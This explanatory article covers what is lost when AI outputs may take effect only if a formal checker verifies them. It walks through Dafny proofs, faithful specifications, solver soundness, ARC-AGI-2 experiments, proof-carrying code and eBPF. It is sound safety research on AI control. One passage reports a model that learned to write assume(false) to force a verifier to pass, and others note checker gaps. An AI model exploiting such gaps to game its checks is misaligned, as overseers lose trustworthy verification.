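# What capability is lost when AI systems may only act on checkable outputs

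## What does it mean for an AI to act only on checkable outputs?

Several AI safety researchers have proposed that an AI system's output should take effect only if a machine can check it. The AI system proposes something, such as a program, an answer to a mathematical question or a command to a machine, and attaches evidence that the proposal meets a stated requirement. A separate, much simpler program tests the evidence. The proposal takes effect only if the evidence passes, so even a good proposal is blocked if its evidence fails.

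When an AI system may act only on checkable outputs, nobody has to trust the system, or even understand it. But the restriction also rules out some work the system could do, because an AI system can often do a task well without being able to produce evidence that it did, and for some tasks nobody knows how to write the requirement down. The size of this loss varies greatly between kinds of work, and for some kinds it changed within 2026.

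The *specification* is the requirement written in a formal language. The *certificate* is the evidence that comes with an output, and the *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects the output and certificate together. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right to guarantee that an accepted output meets the requirement: the checker, the specification, and any model of the hardware or the world that the specification relies on. The AI system is outside the trusted base. If it writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it and the mistake only wastes time.

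### One function, step by step

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, so a program and its specification sit in the same file. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use a Dafny function that finds the largest number in a list as their running example. A version of it, with a full postcondition, looks like this:

```
method Largest(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
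  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Suppose a person writes the first four lines and an AI system writes the rest. The `requires` line is the precondition, which means the caller must supply a list with at least one element. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which means the result `m` must be at least as large as every element and must itself be an element. The program between the braces walks through the list and keeps the largest number so far. On the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, `m` takes the values 3, 3, 4, 4, 5.

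The three `invariant` lines have no effect when the program runs. They serve the verifier, which cannot try the loop on every possible list and needs a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the statement is that `m` is the largest of the first `i` elements. The verifier must then establish three things, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) sets out for Dafny loops in general:

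1. The invariants hold at the start. At that point `i` is 1 and `m` is the first element, so `m` is the largest of one number. The condition `1 <= a.Length` comes from the precondition.
2. Each pass preserves them. If the next element is larger than `m`, it is also larger than everything before it, and it becomes the new `m`. Otherwise `m` stays and is still the largest.
3. They imply the postcondition when the loop stops. The loop stops when `i` is no longer below the length, and the first invariant keeps `i` from exceeding it, so `i` equals the length. "Largest of the first `i` elements" has become "largest of all".

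The loop must also end, and it does, because the distance between `i` and the length shrinks on every pass.

*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes how Dafny automates this reasoning. Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, and computes a *weakest precondition*. The weakest precondition wp(s, Q) is the necessary and sufficient condition for a piece of code s to end in a state where the desired condition Q holds. For an assignment, Dafny computes it by substitution. For example, i ≤ n holds after `i := i + 1` if and only if i + 1 ≤ n holds before it. The remaining step is to prove that the precondition P implies wp(s, Q).

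Dafny negates that formula and passes it to an SMT solver, usually Z3, which searches for values that make the negated formula true. Any such values would be a counterexample. In step 2, a counterexample would be a position k, no later than i, whose element exceeds `a[i]`, even though all elements before position i are at most `m` and `m` is below `a[i]`. If k is i, then `a[i]` would have to exceed itself. If k is earlier, its element is at most `m` and so below `a[i]`. Neither case is possible, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and Dafny accepts the step.

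Researchers call tools of this design, such as Dafny and Verus (for Rust), auto-active verifiers. The author supplies annotations such as invariants, which make up most of the certificate, and the solver finds the remaining steps. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the finished proof contains every step, and a small core program called the kernel checks each one. Such proofs take more work to produce, though automation helps, and accepting one requires trusting less software.

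### A specification that is too weak

If we replace the two `ensures` lines with one requiring the result to be at least zero, we get a postcondition that is true of the largest of a list of natural numbers. But a program that always returns 0 also satisfies it, so the verifier will correctly accept that program. The table shows which results three candidate postconditions allow when the list is 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

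| Output | At least zero | At least every element | An element, and at least every element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | passes | passes | passes |
| 3 | passes | fails | fails |
| 0 | passes | fails | fails |
| 14 (the sum) | passes | passes | fails |
| 100 | passes | passes | fails |

The middle postcondition is the most likely to mislead, because it reads like a definition of "largest". Huang and colleagues point out that verification shows only that the specification allows everything the program does, not whether it also allows far more. A precondition can leave a gap too, because requiring `a.Length > 0` means the specification permits any behaviour on an empty list.

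A *faithful* specification covers everything the user wanted. No checker can test for that by itself, because the user's wishes have no formal version until somebody writes one. Even expert review can miss errors. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, describe a task that asks for the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, with −1 if the number is absent. Their original postcondition accepted the answer "−9 and −8". They found the error by running the postcondition on deliberately wrong outputs. AI systems that write specifications leave similar gaps.

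### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every output that satisfies it. Dafny is not complete. Without the third invariant, the program in the example still returns the largest number, but Dafny rejects it because the remaining invariants do not imply that `m` is an element of the list.

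An unsound checker gives false assurance by accepting incorrect work, while an incomplete checker rejects some correct work. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) deliberately allows checkers to be incomplete. They may reject correct certificates, which reduces coverage but does not affect soundness. In the extreme case, a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. The lost capability therefore comes partly from checkers rejecting correct certificates and partly from AI systems failing to find certificates that exist.

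An apparently sound arrangement can fail in its trusted base. An auto-active verifier such as Verus relies on the solver's answer and on its own translation of the program into solver queries, rather than checking a finished proof. Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers, including Z3, and in three proof-checking programs. Training that rewards an AI system for a passing verdict pushes it towards such gaps. Philipp cites an earlier project in which a model learned to write `assume(false)`, which tells the verifier to assume a falsehood, from which anything can be proved. A checker for untrusted work has to reject that instruction.

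Philipp's remedy is to require certificates from the solver as well. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, a human reviewed the specifications, and verified checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages. This leaves fewer things to trust, but they still include the kernel of Isabelle, the front end of Verus, the programs that read input files, and the human review.

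Lean's reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file that states the theorems without proofs, and the untrusted party submits a "solution" file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, confirms that its statements match the challenge exactly, checks the proofs with several independently written kernels, and rejects any axiom not on the permitted list. The user still has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the tool and its sandbox work, that no single bug affects all the kernels, and that the theorems in the challenge file mean what their author intended.

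An experiment from April 2026 shows how much this matters in practice. AI agents had written a compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that an AI agent then ran the library on more than 105 million malformed or random inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found a crash in the unverified part that reads archive headers and a memory fault in Lean's runtime, on which every compiled Lean program depends. Convenience can also enlarge the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a false proof that Lean displayed as checked because it relied on Lean's compiler and on a flaw outside the kernel that has since been fixed.

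### Why finding a proof is hard and checking it is cheap

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Checking one string takes a single pass to confirm that each step follows a rule. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of Metamath, a proof system whose verifier is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They also note that intermediate results make the search much smaller. If a proof of length 2n splits into two halves that can be searched for separately, the search shrinks from about 2²ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. Loop invariants serve as intermediate results in proofs about programs.

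A puzzle from Philipp makes the asymmetry concrete. Take two unknowns, x and y, each true or false, and four demands:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If the demands were satisfiable, the solver could return values for x and y that anyone could try. They are unsatisfiable, and the word "unsatisfiable" alone leaves nothing to inspect, so the solver supplies a refutation with hints that cite the demands used in each step. The first step uses demands 1 and 2 to show that x is true, because if x were false, demand 1 would force y to be true and demand 2 would fail. The second step uses demands 3 and 4 to show that x cannot be true either, since demand 3 would then force y to be true and demand 4 would fail. The checker only follows the citations and never searches, even when a thousand unknowns give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to rule out.

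Checking a certificate takes little computing time relative to the certificate's length, but some certificates are so long that even reading them once takes substantial computing time.

### What tests, witnesses, statistics and proofs establish

Passing tests is the weakest evidence in common use that a program is correct. A test runs the program on an input whose right answer somebody already knows. A program that returns the last element of a list passes the test "3, 1, 4, 1, 5 gives 5", even if it was supposed to return the largest. More tests would expose the error, but a finite set of tests covers only the inputs it includes, and an AI system that has seen the tests can write a program that passes only those.

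A witness is evidence for one particular output. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with the question of whether one can colour the points of a network with two colours so that every link joins different colours. If the answer is yes, the witness is the colouring. If the answer is no, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of links, because colours must alternate along a loop and cannot do so all the way round an odd one. The user does not need to know how the program found the loop, or even that every uncolourable network contains one. A valid witness proves that the answer it accompanies is correct, but not that the program will be right on the next input. There it may return a wrong answer with an invalid witness, in which case the checker will reject the answer and leave the user without one.

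A statistical guarantee bounds how often something goes wrong. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, its chance of passing n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, that chance is just under 5%, so if a program passes all 3,000, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 0.1% of inputs. This does not show that any particular output is correct. The guarantee also requires future inputs to come from the same source as the tests, and an adversary who picks the inputs can easily violate that condition.

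A formal proof about a program covers every input that the precondition allows, before the program has ever run. For the largest-number function, that means every non-empty list. The proof is only as reliable as the specification and the rest of the trusted base. A formal proof that "the result is at least zero", for example, does not show that the function returns the largest number. The property proved may also be a probability, for instance that a controller causes a blackout less than once in a century. Such a proof is exact about a mathematical model of the grid, so the probability is only as accurate as the model.

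### Who proposes the rule, and why

Tegmark and Omohundro propose the broadest version of the rule. An AI system may write code and the proof that the code is safe, but not the program that checks the proof. They want to build this restriction into hardware, so that computer chips run only code with a valid proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines require a proof before they act. They argue that an AI system far more intelligent than people could manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs but could not prove a falsehood, so a proof is equally reliable whatever the intentions of the system that wrote it. A careful company's safeguards also don't restrict models that other people run on their own machines, but hardware that requires proofs would.

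They support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that holds in all models has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of a proof, so a property could be true even though its proof is far too long for anyone to find.

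Tegmark and Omohundro accept considerable inconvenience and possibly very large expense, but they expect no loss of performance from replacing a neural network with ordinary verified code. They think neural networks owe their power to how they learn, so once a network has learned a good algorithm, verified code could execute it equally well. This requires a way to extract the algorithm from the network, which they hope research into networks' inner workings will provide.

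*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and co-authors, turned the idea into a general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The largest-number function needs no world model beyond the rules of the Dafny language, but an AI system that switches power lines needs one that includes the grid. Critics doubt that anyone can model much of the physical world accurately enough.

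The British research agency ARIA is funding this approach through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was for what ARIA called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed specifications. ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers. By May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, had scaled back that aim, judging in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely than before. Ammann has also redirected £18 million originally set aside for adapting AI models into tools for modelling and proof. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where it now pays teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties.

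## How can the lost capability be measured?

Researchers can measure the lost capability by comparing an AI system that must supply certificates with an *unrestricted baseline*, the same system working on the same tasks without that requirement. *Coverage loss* is the share of tasks that the baseline solves but for which the restricted system produces no accepted output. *Quality loss* is how much worse the restricted system's accepted outputs are than the baseline's, for example slower code or less accurate predictions. *Overhead* is the additional computation, money or time used to produce and check certificates.

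Developers can often reduce one of these by accepting more of another. A longer search for proofs lowers coverage loss but raises overhead. Writing simpler programs, which are easier to prove correct, lowers coverage loss but raises quality loss. A single figure for "capability lost" would not show these tradeoffs.

### Quality loss and overhead

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same three specifications, for a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. The specifications fixed the output for every input, and the AI systems had to write the programs in Dafny and prove them correct. Both proved everything, so they would get the same coverage figure. But on the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimised program took 0.13 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8. The specifications allowed this difference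 because they did not cover speed. Claude's three programs also took far more money and time to produce, an estimated $1,026 and 21 hours against $47 and 33 minutes for GPT-6 Astra's. The experiment shows how much quality can vary among outputs that all pass the same check, but it doesn't measure the quality lost by requiring proofs, because it had no baseline without them.

The speed gap between verified and ordinary code is hard to interpret because it reflects differences in tuning as well as the effect of proof. *IsaGraphLib* (2026) presents a library of graph algorithms with proofs in Isabelle. The simple ones run within a factor of ten of standard libraries, and some match them, but some complex ones are a hundred times slower. However, developers have tuned some of the standard code for decades, while the verified library has included efficient code for less than a year. In another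 comparison, on 65 large proofs, a verified proof checker from Philipp ran as fast as an unverified one on a single processor thread.

A measure of overhead should state its unit, because models can compare differently in tokens and in dollars. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was among the models with the best accuracy for the number of tokens they used on three of eight benchmarks, but for the dollars they cost on only one. The total should also include failed attempts. On *Vero* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI agents to build whole software repositories with proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting spent $2,865 and completed 27 repositories, or $106 each. The median successful run cost $43. Much of the difference is money spent on runs that never finished, which had a higher median cost of $53.

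### Why tasks drop out

For a task to survive the rule, four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone can write a specification for it.
2. The specification is faithful.
3. A solution exists in a form the checker can handle. Djinnlang, for instance, has no way to express programs whose parts run at the same time and share data.
4. The AI system finds the certificate before its time or money runs out.

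If the baseline solves N tasks, the number that survive is N multiplied by four rates. Each rate must be measured only on the tasks that met all the earlier conditions. Suppose the specification writer and the prover each fail on 20% of tasks. If they fail on the same tasks, 80% survive, and if they never fail on the same task, 60% survive. Multiplying the two overall success rates would give 64% in both cases. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), the AI system writes a specification first and then writes code to fit it. The choice of specification therefore changes how hard the later work is, which is a reason to expect failures at different stages to be linked.

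In an invented example, the baseline solves 80 of 100 tasks. Someone can write a specification for 90% of these, and 60% of the specifications are faithful. For 95% of the tasks with faithful specifications, the AI system finds a solution and a certificate that the checker accepts. The 95% rate covers conditions 3 and 4 together.

80 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 41

About 41 tasks remain, so the coverage loss is 39 out of 80, or 49%. The table's right-hand column shows what would happen if one condition always held and the other rates stayed the same.

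| Condition | Share that survives | Tasks left | Final total if this share were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can write a specification | 90% | 72 | 46 |
| The specification is faithful | 60% | 43 | 68 |
| The AI system finds an acceptable solution and certificate | 95% | 41 | 43 |

Improving faithfulness would help most, since perfectly faithful specifications would add 27 tasks and a perfect prover would add only two. Even a gain of one percentage point helps most there, because faithfulness has the lowest rate and the same gain raises the total by a larger proportion. The invented 60% rate is plausible, since GPT-5.5 wrote correct specifications for only 57% of the programming problems that Xie and colleagues set, though it wrote correct code for 98%.

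The gain could be smaller than in the table, because stricter specifications are often harder to prove. If making every specification faithful lowered the final rate from 95% to 80%, the total would be 58 rather than 68.

The example counts an acceptance only if the specification is faithful, but the checker cannot detect whether it is. If the AI system finds certificates as often for unfaithful specifications as for faithful ones, the checker will accept outputs for 68 of the 72 tasks that have a specification. For 27 of those 68, the specification is unfaithful, so the output may be wrong. An evaluator who counts every acceptance would therefore report a coverage loss of 15% instead of 49%.

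An evaluator can isolate one condition by making sure that an earlier one holds. *SWE-Proof* (2026) does this for repairs to real software by running agents once with a specification they wrote themselves and once with a correct one. The difference between the scores shows how much the agents lose by having to write the specification.

### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing a restricted system with a baseline that runs on a different model mixes the effect of the restriction with the difference between the models. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) avoids this problem in a study of a milder restriction. It gave each of ten models the same questions with and without a requirement to answer in a format such as JSON, then compared the scores. Average accuracy on reasoning questions fell by 1 to 9 percentage points in six open-weight models. Three newer commercial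 models lost almost nothing or improved when the prompt merely asked for the format, so a loss measured on one model may not apply to a newer one.

Using the same tasks also lets an evaluator compare results one task at a time. Lee and colleagues found that about a quarter of the answers that were right in free form became wrong in a required format. Average accuracy fell by much less because other answers changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on two attempts. Careful evaluators therefore repeat their runs.

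Comparisons can also mislead when one system gets more attempts than the other. A system with a checker can keep trying until something passes, so if the baseline gets only one attempt, the checker's measured benefit includes the gains from the extra attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found the same problem in research on groups of AI agents that exchange messages. In 123 comparisons, a group beat a single model that answered once, but the advantage disappeared in 53 of them when the single model could also draw several samples.

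Exactly equal budgets are rarely possible, because attempts, tokens, money and waiting time don't rise together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for unequal budgets carries over to certificates:

- If the restricted system had at least as much of each relevant resource as the baseline and still scored lower, the requirement cost something, at least with the method it used.
- If it had no more than the baseline and scored at least as high, the requirement cost nothing on those tasks.
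- If it had less and scored lower, the comparison settles nothing.

Measuring the loss also requires accounting for the baseline's mistakes. In the invented example, the baseline gets 20 of the 100 tasks wrong. If the check blocks all 20 wrong outputs, that is a gain, but counting only delivered outputs, which fall from 100 to 41, would treat those 20 as lost capability.

The value of the gain depends on how much harm a mistake does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which it is worth answering. At t = 0.5, a mistake loses 1 point, so the baseline scores 80 − 20 = 60 and the restricted system scores 41. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so the baseline scores 80 − 180 = −100 and the restricted system still scores 41. The two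 systems score the same when a mistake loses about 2 points. In this example, the restriction is probably not worthwhile for a draft that somebody will read anyway, but it probably is for a command to a power grid.

An evaluator has to grade the blocked outputs too, to find out which were correct. *I-CALM* (2026) does this with models that may decline to answer. Each model first chooses whether to answer and then has to answer regardless, which shows how many correct answers it would have withheld.

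### An experiment with 120 puzzles

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with checkable ones on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to one or more new grids. At least two people without training solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A solver needs only to produce the right grid, but one can also require a program that performs the transformation, which anyone can check by running it on the worked examples. ARC-AGI-2 is useful for measuring the capability lost when outputs must be checkable, because solvers in the baseline can do the whole task without producing a checkable output.

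The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash throughout and compared three methods:

- **Direct answers.** The model predicted each new grid 12 times, and the most common predictions became its two permitted attempts.
- **Program sampling.** The model wrote up to 16 programs per puzzle. The researchers ran them on the worked examples and submitted the answer of the program that reproduced the most, along with the best-ranked different answer.
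- **Program search.** The model wrote one or two programs, and an evolutionary algorithm then altered and recombined them, scoring each new version on the worked examples. With larger budgets, the algorithm could occasionally ask the model for a change.

The programs in the main comparison used a set of 91 functions for handling grids. A puzzle counted as solved only if every new grid was right in at least two of three runs.

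| Solved by | Puzzles (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | 93 |
| The best program method | 68 |
| At least one program method | 72 |
| Direct answers only | 28 |
| Programs only | 7 |
| Both direct answers and programs | 65 |
| Neither | 20 |

Direct answers solved 93 puzzles and programs solved 68, a net loss of 25. The gross loss is larger. Even when the results of both program methods are pooled, programs failed on 28 of the 93 puzzles that direct answers solved, or 30%. Programs also solved seven puzzles that direct answers never did. An earlier paper, *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), trained the same kind of network on the same data both to write programs and to answer directly, and also found that each approach solved puzzles the other did not.

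The sample is small, but the difference is probably not chance. *PolyRoute* (2026) gives a rule of thumb: when two systems attempt the same n tasks and disagree on a fraction d of them, the smallest difference a strict test will usually detect is 3.42 × √(d/n). Direct answers and pooled programs disagreed on 35 of 120 puzzles, so the threshold is about 17 percentage points, or 20 puzzles, and the observed difference is 21. Eight runs of one search configuration, with identical starting programs, scored from 63.3 to 68.3, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

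#### Unequal budgets

Direct answering used 16.7 model calls per puzzle because each new grid needed separate calls. The program methods had at most 16, and the search used about half of that on average, so some of the 25-puzzle gap could be due to the budget. The results also depend on the number of program methods. When the researchers also allowed programs in ordinary Python instead of the special vocabulary, the puzzles that only direct answers solved fell from 28 to 21, and those that only programs solved rose from 7 to 9.

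A second experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, largely rules out the budget as the explanation. With a single prediction per new grid, direct answering scored 94.9 out of 120. The best of eight Python programs scored 73.0, even though the program method made several times as many calls, with similar numbers of tokens per call. With eight predictions per grid, direct answering reached 110.2. So the requirement lowered scores more on the stronger model, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found for formats. However, the puzzles are public, so either model may have seen some of them in training, and a memorised answer would probably help direct answering more than program writing.

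The first experiment also gives an estimate of overhead. Direct answering with one prediction per grid scored 63.8 using 1.4 calls per puzzle. Program search needed 5.2 calls, almost four times as many, to reach a similar score of 64.7. These scores include partial credit for puzzles with several new grids, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

#### Why the programs failed

For 106 of the 120 puzzles, the model found a program that passed the check by reproducing every worked example, but the best method solved only 68. So on at least 38 puzzles, a program that reproduced all the examples gave a wrong answer on a new grid. This also happened on 27 of the 28 puzzles that the model solved only by answering directly.

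In one of the puzzles, the rule is to recolour every plus-shaped yellow cluster light blue. If the pluses in the examples have five cells and no other yellow cluster does, a program that recolours every five-cell yellow cluster will also reproduce the examples, but it will fail on a new grid that contains a yellow five-cell L. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that people settle on the intended rule because they share habits of thought that the examples alone don't supply.

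With program sampling at 16 programs per puzzle, at least one program reproduced all the examples on 102 to 106 puzzles. One of those programs also got the new grids right on only 71 or 72 puzzles, and the selection method submitted a correct one on 61 to 64. Only about 69% of the puzzles passed the middle step, getting the new grids right, compared with roughly 87% for each of the other steps, so improving that step would help most. Quadrupling the search limits changed none of the 188 outcomes in which the search had reached them.

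In the framework above, the worked examples are an unfaithful specification. A count of accepted programs would have shown almost no coverage loss. We can see the loss only because ARC-AGI-2 has an answer key, which real users seldom have.

#### What the check saved

Checkable outputs also let a system decide when to stop. The program methods could stop early once they had found two programs that reproduced every example but gave different answers on the new grids. With a limit of 16 calls, program sampling left 38% of its calls unused without changing its score. Program search left 49% unused. When program sampling stopped at the first program that reproduced every example, it left 73% of its calls unused, but its score fell from 66.3 to 56.0 because that program was often wrong.

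Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues contrast this with direct answering, which has no such check. Direct answering could still stop when several predictions agree, but agreement is weaker evidence, and they did not test how much this would save. The 5.2 calls per puzzle already include the saving from the check, so that saving doesn't cancel the overhead.

The check also let an evolutionary algorithm improve the model's programs. Starting from two programs, the algorithm raised the score by about nine puzzles without further calls to the model, and typically took seven seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. It solved none of the puzzles without the model's programs to start from.

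#### How far the result carries over

Reproducing a few examples is much weaker evidence than a formal proof, but a proof would need a formal statement of the rule, and finding the rule is the whole difficulty of the puzzle. The loss of the 25 puzzles therefore comes from requiring a program that fits the examples, and it doesn't indicate how often an AI system would fail to prove a program correct when given the rule.

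The capability lost also depends on the method. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues did not try letting the model answer first and then write a program that explains its answer. Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that a similar division of labour works well in school mathematics. When they trained one model both to solve problems and to write solutions that a weaker model could check, it got 22.3% right. When one model solved the problems and a second rewrote the solutions for checking, the pair got 56.9%, against 57.0% for the solver alone. The weaker model is a neural network and can be fooled, so it is not a sound checker.

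ARC-AGI-2 is now close to solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the best score in this year's competition as 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with AI agents that write and test programs. That entry also has a component that revises the resulting answers, so its score doesn't show what programs alone can achieve, but it does show that a system that tests programs can score far above the 57% that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached.

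## What did earlier systems that accept only checked programs and answers give up?

Engineers have run systems under rules of this kind since the 1990s. The oldest examples protect an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls memory and devices. Users want to add their own code to the kernel because it runs faster there, but one bad memory access can crash the whole machine.

### Proof-carrying code

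*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for a kernel to accept machine code from untrusted sources if a proof of safety comes with it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) provides the underlying theorems and a second application.

Their smallest example is a kernel that keeps a table with one entry per user. Each entry has two words of memory, a tag and a data word. Users may read both words of their own entry, but they may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose a user submits a program that adds 1 to the data word whenever that is allowed. Four steps follow:

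1. The host publishes a safety policy. It contains rules for reading and writing memory, and a precondition that describes the state in which the host will start the program. Here the precondition says that register r0 holds the address of the tag, that the program may read addresses r0 and r0 + 8, and that it may write to r0 + 8 if the tag is not zero.
2. The user computes a *verification condition*, a formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The computation starts at the last instruction and works backwards. Each read adds the demand that its address is readable, each write adds the demand that its address is writable, and each branch splits the formula into two cases. For this program, the precondition must imply that r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8 are readable, and that r0 + 8 is writable if the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not zero.
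3. The user proves the formula and sends the proof with the machine code. One step of the proof is that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. Processor arithmetic wraps round at 2⁶⁴, so this holds only if r0 is a valid register value, which the precondition guarantees.
4. The host computes the verification condition again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula. If somebody has altered the code on the way, the formula will usually have changed and the proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered code is safe too.

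The proof checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds on this example. The program then runs at full speed with no further checks.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that inspect each message arriving from a network and determine whether to pass it to an application. They wrote four filters by hand in machine-level code for a 175 MHz processor.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
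|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |

On 200,000 recorded packets, the proved filters ran about ten times as fast as filters in the Berkeley Packet Filter, the standard system of the time, which interpreted and checked each instruction as it ran. They were also about 25% faster than machine code with safety checks inserted before memory accesses. The researchers observed roughly 1,000 packets a second on their network. At that rate, the TCP filter's speed would make up for the time spent checking it in about one second (1,200 packets) compared with the Berkeley Packet Filter, and in about half a minute (28,000 packets) compared with the code with inserted checks.

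Carrying proofs didn't slow these programs down, and they ran faster than programs made safe by other methods. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no human help. But the researchers tested only four filters, which they chose and wrote themselves, so the results can't show what share of useful programs the rule would accept. The policy also kept the task easy by prohibiting loops and requiring only that a filter finish and access no forbidden memory, so even a filter that rejected every packet would have passed.

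Necula and Lee tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum routine. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's own C version, and the host checked its proof in 3.6 milliseconds. However, they had to write the loop invariant by hand, and they regarded finding invariants as the main obstacle to automatic proofs. Language models can now often do this job. For programs that are too hard to prove, they suggested inserting a few run-time checks to simplify the formula, which would cause some quality loss but avoid coverage loss.

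### Safe programs that Linux rejects

Linux now uses eBPF, a descendant of the Berkeley Packet Filter, to run users' programs in its kernel for networking, security and monitoring. These programs come without proofs, so a part of the kernel called the verifier has to establish, within fixed limits on time and memory, that each one is safe. It follows the paths through the program and records which values each register could hold. If these records are too imprecise to show that an operation is safe, the verifier rejects the program. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, points out that the compiler may already have derived the missing facts but normally has no way to pass them to the kernel.

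*Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) gives a short example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program takes a random 32-bit number and shifts it right by 31 places while copying the sign bit, so the result is 0 or −1. A bitwise AND with −134 then leaves either 0 or −134. A later faulty instruction runs only if the value is −136, which is impossible. But the verifier records only which bits could be set, not that they are either all set or all clear, so it treats −136 as possible. It therefore follows the impossible branch, finds the faulty instruction and rejects the program.

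In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 936 reports of trouble with the verifier and reproduced 235 rejections on a recent kernel. The program had a real bug in 191 of these, but the source code was correct in the other 44, or 19%. The fix for those 44 was in the compiler in 18 cases, the software environment in 14 and the verifier itself in 12. Because these figures cover only rejected programs, they don't show how often the verifier rejects a safe one. The sample also leaves out false rejections that newer kernels no longer produce.

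Developers usually respond by rewriting the program. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of three large eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier, all to programs that were already safe. They also examined two problems from research projects.

| Workaround | Cases |
|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
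| Steering the compiler towards code that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Rewriting code so that the verifier keeps track of a value | 15 |
| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Writing a new version of a standard function | 1 |

One of the research projects, BMC, speeds up a popular data cache by answering requests inside the kernel. The design needs two programs, but its developers had to split them into seven to stay within a Linux limit, and passing information between the pieces takes time. Linux has since raised that limit. The developers also had to cap the size of the data that BMC handles.

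The developers in these cases kept working until the verifier accepted something, so the losses were extra work, slower programs and missing features. A programmer who gives up leaves no such change behind, so the 72 cases can't show how many programs Linux users abandoned.

#### Recovering rejected programs

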